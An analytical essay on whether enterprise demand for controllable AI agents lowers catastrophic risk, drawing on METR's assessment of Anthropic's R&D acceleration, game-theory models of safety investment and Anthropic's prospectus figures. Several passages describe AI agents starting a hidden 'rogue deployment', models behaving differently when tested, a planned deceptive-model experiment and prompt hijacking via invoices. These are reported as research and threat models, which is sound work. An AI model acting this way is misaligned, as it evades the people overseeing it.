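# Indirect channels by which enterprise caution could lower catastrophic AI risk

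## Enterprise caution, catastrophic risk and what would connect them

Enterprise caution is business buyers' preference for AI systems that work reliably, do only what the buyer allows, leave records an auditor can read, and come with someone who is liable when they fail. It shows most clearly in how companies treat AI agents. An agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a browser, a database or a payment system, to carry out a task over many steps with little or no human approval between them.

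A bank might use an AI agent to process suppliers' invoices. The agent reads each invoice, matches it against the purchase order, looks up the supplier's account details and drafts a payment. Its login doesn't allow it to release money, so the draft waits until an employee approves it. The bank also logs every step so that it can trace errors later. If the agent misreads an amount, or a fraudster puts false account details in an invoice, the result is usually a bad draft that an employee deletes. These controls make the process somewhat slower, but they let the bank undo most mistakes.

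The bank does this to protect its own money. Catastrophic risk, by contrast, is the chance that AI causes mass casualties, damage on a national or global scale, or a lasting loss of human control, whether through people's misuse of a system or through the system's own actions. Even ten thousand wrongly paid invoices would not come close to that level of harm. At least one developer considers catastrophic risk serious enough to disclose to investors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026, and NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* quotes a warning from the prospectus that "sufficiently advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" unless companies develop and deploy them responsibly.

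### Why the direct effect is small

The bank's restriction has some direct effect. If a widely sold model misbehaved in the same way for many customers at once, those who had given their agents narrow permissions would suffer less, and so would the people who depend on them. But the restriction consists of a login, a queue and a log in the bank's own software, so it limits only the copy of the model that the bank uses, and another customer can give the same model full control of its accounts.

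More importantly, so can the company that built it. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, including unreleased ones. A developer can let such a model work on its code, experiments and the training of the next model, where no customer's permissions apply. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concludes in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents in use inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge.

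Developers write the existing restraints on internal deployment themselves. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment (getting a model to act as its developer intends) is exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on the announcement, points out that Anthropic itself draws the line between exempt work and the rest. Amodei also asked Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. A law could impose that wait, but a bank's purchasing department could not, at least not by restricting its own agent.

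### How Anthropic uses its own models

Anthropic's own figures suggest that much of its AI use is out of customers' reach. As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, according to a summary by gentic.news. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, because Claude wrote much of it while the engineer directed and reviewed. It warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

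Leading research is harder than writing code, and Claude's share of it is smaller. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The company used its own models to make those ratings. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, though the data series is short for a projection that far ahead.

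METR, an outside group, has since examined the same subject in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power used for training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

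METR's central estimate is that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark scores into one number. In the passages that thezvi quotes, METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

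METR looked for the cause partly by elimination. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. In Rodriguez's retelling of the argument, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration in late 2025 but cannot explain why it has lasted. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR is very uncertain about the number. If the pace has doubled, the estimate implies that Anthropic would be moving at roughly 1.2 times its old speed without AI.

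AI mostly assists human researchers. In a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reads METR as finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR saw signs, however, that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger part. It found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it says it is not confident about this, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

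Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even the people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. McCandlish argues that explaining publicly what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That is a fair reason, but it leaves the 80% figure as a judgement by well-placed people that no one else can reproduce.

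The published evidence also has weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast. According to Bot Mutiny, estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other methods, and 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. To explain the gap, it suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may understate what its models could do, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

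Estimates from staff polls are much larger. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees with access to the strongest internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats such answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. METR also assessed only one developer.

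The exact multiple matters less to the bank than the fact that the acceleration involved unreleased models. Three of the models behind METR's estimate finished training between July and October 2026, and Anthropic had released none of them. thezvi observes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with the model called Mythos, but the internal models rule this out. Customers could not have seen the acceleration in the products on sale, and they cannot set conditions on models they do not know exist.

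Customers also don't decide when the rules for these models tighten. That depends on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a frontier safety framework (a developer's published policy tying levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards). Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". It is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation by AI is a plausible cause. Rodriguez says that by the time this threshold is met, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development.

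Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also judged that Anthropic's public August risk report understated the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026).

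### Four tests

Buyers' caution can therefore have much effect on catastrophic risk only through an indirect channel, in which it changes something else, such as money, tools, rules or knowledge, and that change lowers the risk. Four questions help to judge any proposed channel.

1. Does caution produce the intermediate thing?
2. Does that thing bear on catastrophic risk?
3. Would it have come about anyway?
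4. Does the same demand also raise the risk?

A rough formula shows how the answers combine. Let *M*₁ be the amount of the intermediate thing (safety research, say) that exists with buyers' caution, and *M*₀ the amount that would exist without it. Let *s* be the reduction in catastrophic risk that each unit brings, and *h* the risk that the same demand adds. The net reduction is then

*s* × (*M*₁ − *M*₀) − *h*

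Nobody has reliable numbers for this formula, but it is useful for seeing when a channel would fail to lower risk. The term in brackets shrinks to zero if caution produces little, or if developers would have produced the same amount without it. If *s* is zero, what caution produces doesn't help, however sincerely buyers ask for it and however much developers spend on it. A channel with real benefits can still do net harm if *h* is large enough.

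A buyer that demands fewer factual errors, such as a law firm, might ask three models questions with known answers and sign a contract with the developer whose model gets the fewest wrong. This demand easily passes the first test. The firm can measure errors, compare sellers and take its money elsewhere, so developers have a clear reason to make their models more accurate.

It fails the second test. A model that makes fewer mistakes about biology is more useful to someone who wants help with a biological weapon, and an agent that has escaped its developer's control is no easier to stop because it knows more facts. One possible exception is that people who supervise agents rely partly on the agents' own reports of what they have done, and false reports would hide problems. But questions with known answers mainly expose ignorance and carelessness, and would not expose a model that knowingly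 misreports what it did.

Developers would want fewer errors even without cautious business buyers, because consumers and the developers' own researchers want the same thing. One way to reduce errors is to train a more capable model, which the developer can then also use internally. So although the law firm's demand for fewer errors is sensible and developers have reason to meet it, meeting it may leave catastrophic risk unchanged or raise it slightly.

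### Seven proposed channels

Seven other candidates deserve more attention. Cautious customers may prefer developers with a reputation for safety, and their payments may fund those developers' safety work. If safety wins contracts, rival developers may copy the practices of the safety leader, which people in the field call a race to the top. Developers may become more careful in general because they fear that a serious incident could lose them their customers' trust. Software that controls what agents may do, identifies them and logs their actions may spread because businesses want it, and developers may then use it on the agents they run in-house. Contracts and insurance policies may attach a financial cost to harm, which gives whoever must pay a reason to prevent it. Voluntary standards that buyers ask their suppliers to meet may later become law, which binds developers whoever their customers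 are. Finally, slow adoption may leave time to learn from warning shots, which are harmful or alarming events, short of catastrophe, that lead people to take a larger danger seriously.

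## How much safety buyers' demand makes a developer supply

The simplest way buyers' caution could help is for a bank to pay for a safer agent, the developer to build a safer model to earn that money, and the developer's own staff to then use that model too. But if the bank adds the safety itself, with a stricter login or further training of its own copy, the developer's model stays the same.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses game theory to work out how an AI developer and its customers divide safety effort. It assumes that one developer sells access to its model to several competing firms, and that each company does whatever earns it the most, given what the others will do. The analysis covers ordinary accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. It leaves out catastrophes, but is still useful because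 it separates the safety that the developer builds in from the safety that its customers add.

### How the model works

The developer and its customers both make the AI safer by training it on more safety data, meaning examples of how it should behave. The developer's data improve the model for every customer, while a firm's own data improve only its own copy. Tsoy doesn't count permissions or approval queues, but they work in much the same way for a bank, because they use its resources and protect only its own operations.

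Events run in four steps.

1. The developer chooses how much safety data to use.
2. Each firm bargains with the developer over the fee for access.
3. Each firm chooses how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The firms compete for customers by choosing how much to produce.

AI lowers a firm's production costs, but accidents add some of the cost back. For each unit the firm sells, the part of the accident cost that more data can reduce is

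b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the firm's own safety data and n is the developer's. The number b reflects how much accidents hurt the firm, through fines or lost reputation, and β sets how quickly more data make accidents rarer. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks the developer's contribution, because general data fit a bank's invoices less well than the bank's own data. The count n starts at 1 rather than 0 to represent whatever safety the model has before any extra training.

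The way to solve such a game is to start near the end. At step 3 a firm already knows what the developer has done, and it adds data until the next example costs as much as it saves in accidents. That gives the firm a target for its total, k + n^ρ:

k_m = (βbA / λ)^(1/(1+β))

λ is what the firm pays per example, and A measures how strongly its profit depends on its unit costs. The firm subtracts what the developer has already supplied and provides the rest. If the developer has supplied more than k_m, the firm adds nothing.

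At step 2, the firm and the developer divide the gain from their deal, measured against the firm doing without AI. The developer's share, φ, is its bargaining power, so at φ = 0.5 each gets half.

The developer, at step 1, therefore asks how much of the value of its data will come back to it as fees. As long as firms still add data of their own, one more example from the developer prevents no accidents at all, because the firms would have reached k_m anyway. It only saves them some money on data. The developer collects a share φ of that saving from each of its m customers and, if they pay a flat subscription, stops at

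n_s = (mφρλ / λ_p)^(1/(1−ρ))

where λ_p is the developer's own cost per example. The accident cost b does not appear in this formula. If the developer supplies so much that firms add nothing, then its data do prevent accidents, and it stops at

n_b = (mφρβbA / λ_p)^(1/(1+ρβ))

which rises with b. The developer chooses the smaller of n_s and n_b, but never less than the baseline of 1.

### Ten banks and one developer

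Tsoy derives formulas but does not fit them to a real market, so the numbers here only illustrate how the formulas behave. Ten banks pay subscriptions to one developer. Bargaining power φ is 0.5, ρ is 0.5, β is 1, each example costs 1 whoever pays for it, and b times A is 10,000.

A bank with a total of x examples loses 10,000/x to accidents. At x = 100, one more example would save it 10,000/100² = 1, which is what the example costs. Each bank therefore aims for a total of 100.

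With ρ = 0.5, n examples from the developer are worth √n to each bank. At n = 6.25 they are worth 2.5, and the next one would add 0.2. That would save the ten banks a total of 2, and the developer would collect half, earning 1 from an example that costs 1. The developer therefore stops at 6.25 examples, and each bank supplies the remaining 97.5.

Now suppose accidents become four times as costly. The banks' target rises to the square root of 40,000, which is 200, and each bank now adds 197.5. The developer stays at 6.25, because another example still saves the banks 2 and earns the developer 1. Accidents happen half as often, which benefits the banks' customers. But the copy that the developer runs in its own offices is no safer than before, because it contains none of the banks' data. As long as buyers add their own safeguards, costlier accidents increase only the buyers' effort.

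The ten banks and the developer would be better off overall if the developer went up to 25 examples. The extra 18.75 examples would cost it 18.75 and save the banks 25 in total. But the developer has to spend the money before any fee is agreed, and it can expect to recover only half of the saving, 12.5, so it doesn't add them. Each bank bargains alone, although all ten would gain from jointly paying the developer to do more.

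Competition among the banks has a different effect, because each bank invests partly to take business from the others. If their services are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), they choose a total twice the 50 that would maximise the whole industry's profit. At the same similarity, charging by the amount of text the model processes instead of by subscription would lower the developer's level from 6.25 to about 4.1, because such fees raise the cost of every sale and let the developer collect less of the savings from its data.

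### When the developer does respond

The developer stops being indifferent to accident costs when n_b becomes the smaller of the two levels, which happens once the developer finds it worthwhile to supply everything the banks would have wanted. This can happen when safety data are expensive for banks but cheap for the developer. In the example here, the switch comes when each item of safety data costs a bank about 12 times what it costs the developer. The last two rows below set the bank's cost at 20.

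| Case | Developer's own level (n) | Each bank adds (k) | Total (k + √n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6.25 | 97.5 | 100 |
| Accidents four times as costly | 6.25 | 197.5 | 200 |
| Data cost each bank 20 per example | about 855 | 0 | about 29 |
| Both changes together | about 2,154 | 0 | about 46 |

In the last two rows, the banks leave safety to the developer, and costlier accidents make the developer do about two and a half times as much safety work. Total safety is lower than in the starting case, so the banks' customers are less well protected. But far more of the safety is built into the model, so it also applies when the developer itself uses the model.

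More customers can bring about the same switch, since the developer pays for its data once and collects from every customer. With b times A held fixed, it takes more than 400 banks. This threshold depends heavily on ρ. It rises to about 310,000 customers if their tasks differ so much that ρ is 0.3, while ten banks are enough if ρ is 0.8. Large developers have many more than 400 business customers, so they may already respond to accident costs, but Tsoy gives no estimate of ρ, and the formulas alone are not enough to tell which pattern describes today's market. The formulas do suggest that buyers influence developers most on problems that buyers cannot fix themselves and that are similar across buyers.

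### A model in which weak requirements backfire

In the ten-bank example, a stricter buyer at worst doesn't change how much safety the developer supplies. But *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes conditions under which a requirement on the buyer makes the final product less safe. In its setup, a developer builds a general model, a specialist firm adapts it for one use, and a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the specialist's product alone. A bank's purchasing standard is not a regulation, but a developer that knew the bank had to meet a certain standard would be in a similar position.

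In the simplest version, the developer and the specialist first agree how to share revenue. The developer then raises safety from zero, and the specialist raises it further. Each pays the square of its own increase, and revenue equals the final safety level. If they share revenue equally, each raises safety by 0.25, so the product ends up at 0.5.

Suppose the regulator now requires 0.49, slightly less than the two firms already achieve. The developer can stop investing, because the specialist will raise safety from 0 to 0.49 alone and still make a tiny profit. The developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. The loss is small here, but it grows with the developer's share of revenue. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any split in which both firms get some of the revenue, some weak requirement lowers safety.

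Tsoy finds no such effect, mainly because the ten banks fill any gap the developer leaves, with or without a legal minimum. Requiring a total of 99 from banks that already want 100 therefore changes nothing. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, by contrast, an unregulated specialist adds the same 0.25 whatever the developer has supplied. If the developer does less, the product gets worse and earns less, so the developer keeps investing to avoid that loss. A legal minimum removes the threat, because the specialist must then fill the gap.

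The timing of the bargain also matters. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the parties fix the revenue shares before anyone invests, so the specialist cannot pay the developer less for leaving it more work. The banks bargain after seeing what the developer did, so poor work lowers the developer's fee. A long fixed-price contract is probably closer to the first arrangement, and frequent renegotiation is probably closer to the second.

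Requirements on the developer work better in both models. If Laufer and colleagues' regulator demands 0.5 from the developer and a final level of 1 from the specialist, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25, again with equal shares. Each firm gains from the other's extra effort, which it could not have relied on without the rule. In the ten-bank example, a rule that the developer must reach 25 would lead each bank to cut its own contribution to 95. The total would stay at 100, so the banks' customers would notice no difference, but the AI model would be safer before it reached the banks, including when the developer's own researchers used it.

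### Harm that no buyer pays for

This analysis covers only accidents that cost the buyer money, and increasing b would not extend it to catastrophes. The formula assumes that accidents become rarer along a smooth curve as safety data accumulate. A firm can estimate that curve for bad legal advice by counting complaints, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes.

The market would also fail to prevent the harm because most of it would fall on people who are neither buyers nor sellers. Such harm is called an externality, and neither side counts it in the price. Suppose the banks bear only a hundredth of the harm that their accidents cause. In the example, their safety target grows with the square root of the harm they bear, so they would aim for a tenth of the safety they would choose if they bore all of it. In a catastrophe, their share would be far smaller than a hundredth, since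 a bank cannot lose more than everything it owns.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to AI companies. A company has less reason to prevent harm that is spread over many people, arrives late or is hard to trace to its source. A developer that delays a release for more testing also risks losing market share to a less careful rival. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that markets give companies reasons to make products safe for their customers, but too few reasons to protect everyone else.

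Support for this argument comes mostly from theory and experience in other industries. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market, and added that concern for its reputation might lead a developer to invest more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives another reason to expect too little investment: safety research has high upfront costs, and much of the benefit goes to others. However, it finds little evidence that the major developers are too poor to pay the damages a court might order. If that is right, their ability to pay is less of a problem than whether anyone could make them pay.

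Two of Tsoy's other assumptions look restrictive. One is that only the buyers bear the cost of accidents. If the law moved part of that cost to the developer, one might expect the developer to invest more, but in an extension of the model it just raises its fees, and everyone invests as before. New liability, for harm that nobody pays for today, does raise the total level of safety as long as it doesn't cut profits too much. Even then the developer may insist that its customers do the extra work. In the ten-bank example its own level would still not move. (Liability caps, which limit what a buyer can recover, would weaken the effect further.)

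The other assumption is that there is only one developer. Tsoy argues that having several developers would lower the fees and leave investment unchanged, provided that customers find it hard to switch. This seems too optimistic in one respect, because each developer would have fewer customers to collect from. If two developers served five banks each, the formula for n_s would give 1.56 instead of 6.25. The argument may also be too pessimistic, because customers in this extension are matched with a developer before it invests, so a developer can't attract them by being safer.

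In the model, the same demand could also raise one kind of risk. Safer AI is cheaper to use, so firms produce more with it, and any harm to consumers that safety data cannot reduce grows with sales. Tsoy therefore finds that counting harm to consumers does not always justify more spending on safety.

### Whether reliability carries over to catastrophic safety

The best reply to the externality argument is that buyers and the public may want the same thing for different reasons. To protect its money, a bank wants an agent that follows instructions, stays within its assignment and resists hijacking, in which an attacker hides commands in an invoice or web page that the agent reads. An agent that reliably stayed within its assignment would also not start the kind of rogue deployment that METR describes, so the public would be protected without paying for it. This reply works only if improving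 the product also makes it safer in the dangerous cases, and the available results from 2026 are only indirect evidence about that.

*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) found that models followed a smaller share of their instructions when a prompt contained many of them, largely because particular pairs of instructions interfered with each other. A single rewrite of the prompt raised the share by 11 percentage points for the weakest model and made almost no difference for strong ones. A business would welcome such a gain, but the test measured whether models complied, not whether their output was correct or safe, and the paper cautions against treating a higher score as a sign of greater trustworthiness.

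A model that follows instructions well can be dangerous when the wrong person is instructing it. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) presents a training method that adds constraints to prompts so that a model learns to follow them better, and acknowledges that the same method could make a model comply more readily with harmful instructions. This warning isn't an experimental result, but the reasoning is hard to dispute.

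Safety training can also make a model worse at what buyers pay for. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) compared versions of Qwen3-4B, a small model. The safety-trained version scored 10.6 points lower on following instructions over a long conversation, and it also scored lower on general knowledge. A separate monitor that steered the conversation without changing the model had little effect on either score. A buyer who compared the versions on instruction-following alone would have reason to pick the one without safety training. Larger models may not show the same trade-off, but the result counts against assuming that safety and performance improve together.

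A buyer may not notice that a model has become less safe, because tests can miss the change. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, with errors such as unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as before on standard benchmarks. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and can behave differently in each.

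That matters most for staying within an assignment. The bank sees its agent work behind a restricted login, with a record of every step, where overstepping would gain the agent little and the bank would probably notice. Even a model with aims of its own would have every reason to behave well there, so good behaviour is weak evidence about how an unreleased, more capable model would act with wide access to the developer's code. The developer could fully meet the bank's demand without either of them learning much about how the model acts when it has a real opportunity to overstep.

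Resistance to hijacking is the most promising candidate. An attacker's hidden command works much the same way whether the agent belongs to a bank or to the developer, so resistance that the developer trains into the model should protect both. This is an inference from how the attack works, since the experiments above tested instruction-following, not hijacking. A bank can't easily provide this resistance itself, and many businesses face the same attack. The developer in Tsoy's model responds to costlier accidents under these conditions. Resistance to hijacking would reduce only the catastrophic risk that comes from outsiders taking over an agent. It would not reduce the risk from an agent that exceeds its assignment with no attacker involved, or from one that obeys a harmful order from the developer's own staff.

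## Customer revenue as funding for safety-focused developers

A developer can also spend customer revenue on safety research that no customer asked for. The developer in Tsoy's model never does this, because it invests only what it expects to earn back in fees, but a real company may care about more than profit. If a bank buys its invoice agent from such a company, part of the fee might pay a researcher to study how models deceive the people supervising them.

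Five claims connect that fee to a lower catastrophic risk:

1. Useful safety research requires the most capable models.
2. Those models cost a great deal of money.
3. Business customers supply the money on terms that let the developer be careful.
4. The developer spends enough of it on safety.
5. The safety gained outweighs the danger from the faster AI progress that the same money buys.

Anthropic is the natural company to test them on. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), its founders left OpenAI because they worried it was not on a path to develop AI safely. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, and in October 2026 it had to disclose its finances to list its shares.

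### Why safety researchers want frontier models

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic gives four reasons for working on the most capable models. Many of the worst problems might arise only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models; in debate, for example, models argue against each other to help a human judge the answer. Researchers also need to see how a method's effects change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only experiments on them could produce convincing evidence of the danger.

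An experiment Anthropic was planning in 2023 shows why model size could matter. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes how Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, wanted to build a version of Claude with a public goal, such as answering helpfully, and a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. His team would then check whether standard training removed the deception. Co-founder Jared Kaplan pointed out that naive deception might disappear in training just because it is inefficient. Hubinger agreed, but said it would be hard to know whether the team had simply not tried hard enough to make the model deceptive. A small model makes that problem worse, since it may be too weak to sustain a deception that a larger one could.

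Some safety research doesn't need such models. For example, other researchers can cheaply build on the finding that safety training made Qwen3-4B worse at following instructions, though they would need larger models to test whether it holds at that scale.

A stronger objection is that researchers can use a frontier model without working for the company that built it, as METR's staff did when they studied Anthropic's research. But Anthropic gave them access and decided what they could publish, and outsiders cannot change how a company trains its next model. Anthropic also argues that someone has to build new safety research into real systems quickly, which is easier inside a developer. These replies make a good case for doing safety research at frontier developers, but they don't establish that the world needed another frontier developer to do it.

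### Who has paid for Anthropic's models

The accounts come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus the company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. Daily Sabah (2026) reports revenue of $41 million for 2023, as well as the later revenue and operating losses in the table below. The computing costs for 2024 and 2025 are based on Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), which reports that the 2025 cost was about three times the 2024 cost. The 2026 computing cost is from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026). The last column divides revenue by total operating costs, which are revenue plus the operating loss.

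| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Computing and infrastructure | Operating costs covered by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | $2.98 billion | about $2.4 billion | 11% |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | $7.33 billion | 36% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $0.69 billion | $8.95 billion | 96% |

Anthropic made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026. It still had a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting loss that took no cash out of the company. Some investors hold loans that they can swap for shares. Those loans became more valuable as Anthropic's value rose, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss for the company.

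By a rough calculation, customers paid for 69% of Anthropic's spending from its founding through June 2026. By the end of that month the company had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to the prospectus passage that thezvi quotes, so it had spent $9.4 billion more than it had taken in from customers. Revenue from 2023 to June 2026 was about $21.3 billion, which puts total spending at about $30.7 billion.

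The calculation leaves out interest income, which Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, report was more than $1 billion in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic also spent $1 billion of interest, the customers' share would fall to about 67%. The calculation also uses recorded revenue, which can differ from the cash customers had paid by that date, and omits bills Anthropic had not yet paid. Shares given to staff cost the company no cash but do cost its other shareholders something. The table provides a partial check because it counts costs when they arise, whether or not Anthropic has paid them. By that method, customers covered 64% of operating costs from 2024 to June 2026.

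Both results hide a change over time. About three-quarters of all the revenue came in the first half of 2026. In 2024 customers covered only about a ninth of the costs, so investors paid for most of the earlier models and the research done on them. Investors probably paid only because they expected customers to follow, which means customers influenced Anthropic's funding before they spent much. But investors were betting on how much businesses would buy, not necessarily on how cautious those businesses would be.

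A lack of money does not seem to limit safety research at Anthropic now. The cash and investments the company held in June could have covered its operating costs, at the rate of early 2026, for almost four years with no revenue. One more bank paying for an invoice agent therefore does not determine whether Anthropic can afford another safety researcher. Customer revenue matters more for the computing that Anthropic has promised to buy over the next decade, which costs far more than those reserves.

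### Whether buyers are paying for caution

More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from more than 950 a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). More than 1,900 of them brought in at least $1 million. Net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that the same group of customers was spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, even after accounting for those who left or cut back.

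Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) summarises a Fortune interview in which Amodei said that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, and that the same qualities are necessary to avoid disaster. If he is right, customers' caution brought in the revenue, which would fit this channel well.

Customers' purchases suggest a different explanation. Daily Sabah credits Anthropic's early focus on coding with attracting business customers, and Hindustan Times attributes much of the recent growth to companies that use Claude to write software and do office work. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025) reported late-2025 forecasts that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would soon reach $1 billion in annualised revenue, while the company expected about $4.7 billion in total revenue for that year. Claude Code's share would be roughly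 a fifth, but this estimate compares an annualised rate with a full year's sales and leaves out coding products that other companies build on Claude. The same forecast put total revenue for 2026 at $15.2 billion, which Anthropic passed in six months, so the share may have changed a lot since.

Coding suits a cautious buyer because programmers can read, test and undo an agent's changes before customers see them. But a company could value these safeguards and still choose Claude simply because it writes the best code.

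The slowdown in the third quarter of 2026 fits that reading. Revenue grew by about 45% over the previous quarter, down from about 140% in the second. thezvi blames model quality, because users disliked several versions of Opus while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He expected growth to recover because the newer Opus 5.5 was better. This is one commentator's interpretation, and he also mentions claims that summer demand is weaker. Support for Amodei's explanation would require evidence that some customers chose Claude over a more capable rival because they thought it safer, which revenue and retention figures cannot provide.

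Enterprise caution adds to Anthropic's safety research budget only if businesses buy more from Anthropic because they care about control or audit trails. Careless customers' money can fund the same research, so the budget could be large even if caution added nothing to it.

Anthropic also has less financial freedom than its size suggests. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage. Some have committed to minimum spending, but others can move their work to a rival at any time. Five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year, although their share fell from 36% in the first quarter to 21% in the third. Sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 48% of revenue in the first half, and all three companies also sell or build competing models.

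Anthropic estimates that between 5% and 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies or commercial terms. It keeps charging such customers while it investigates. Its revenue over that period was about $33 billion, so they accounted for roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Some of the violations may have been unrelated to safety, but stricter enforcement would reduce revenue in the short run.

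### How much reaches safety research

Press accounts of the prospectus give no figure for safety research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) has the most detailed breakdown of computing costs. It attributes at least $5.93 billion of the first-half total to training, research and Claude's use inside the company, without listing safety separately. Anthropic told investors that it uses a single pool of computers for all purposes, and it does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers.

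Funding announcements are no more precise. When Anthropic (2026) raised $65 billion in May, it said it expected the money to advance its safety and interpretability research (work on understanding what happens inside a model) and expand its computing, but it didn't say how much would go to the research. In February, Anthropic had said a $30 billion round would fund frontier research, product development and infrastructure, without mentioning safety separately.

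A published percentage would still be hard to interpret, because it would depend on what the company counts as safety research. In 2023 Anthropic divided its research into three kinds. Capabilities research makes models better at any sort of task. "Alignment capabilities" covers ways of training models to be more helpful, honest and harmless, and "alignment science" tests whether those methods work and would keep working on stronger models. Alignment capabilities research often makes products more valuable. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they prefer. Anthropic counts it as safety research because later safety methods built on it, but a sceptic could say that any developer would have paid for it anyway. Alignment science is less likely to pay for itself, so its budget would be the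 more useful number.

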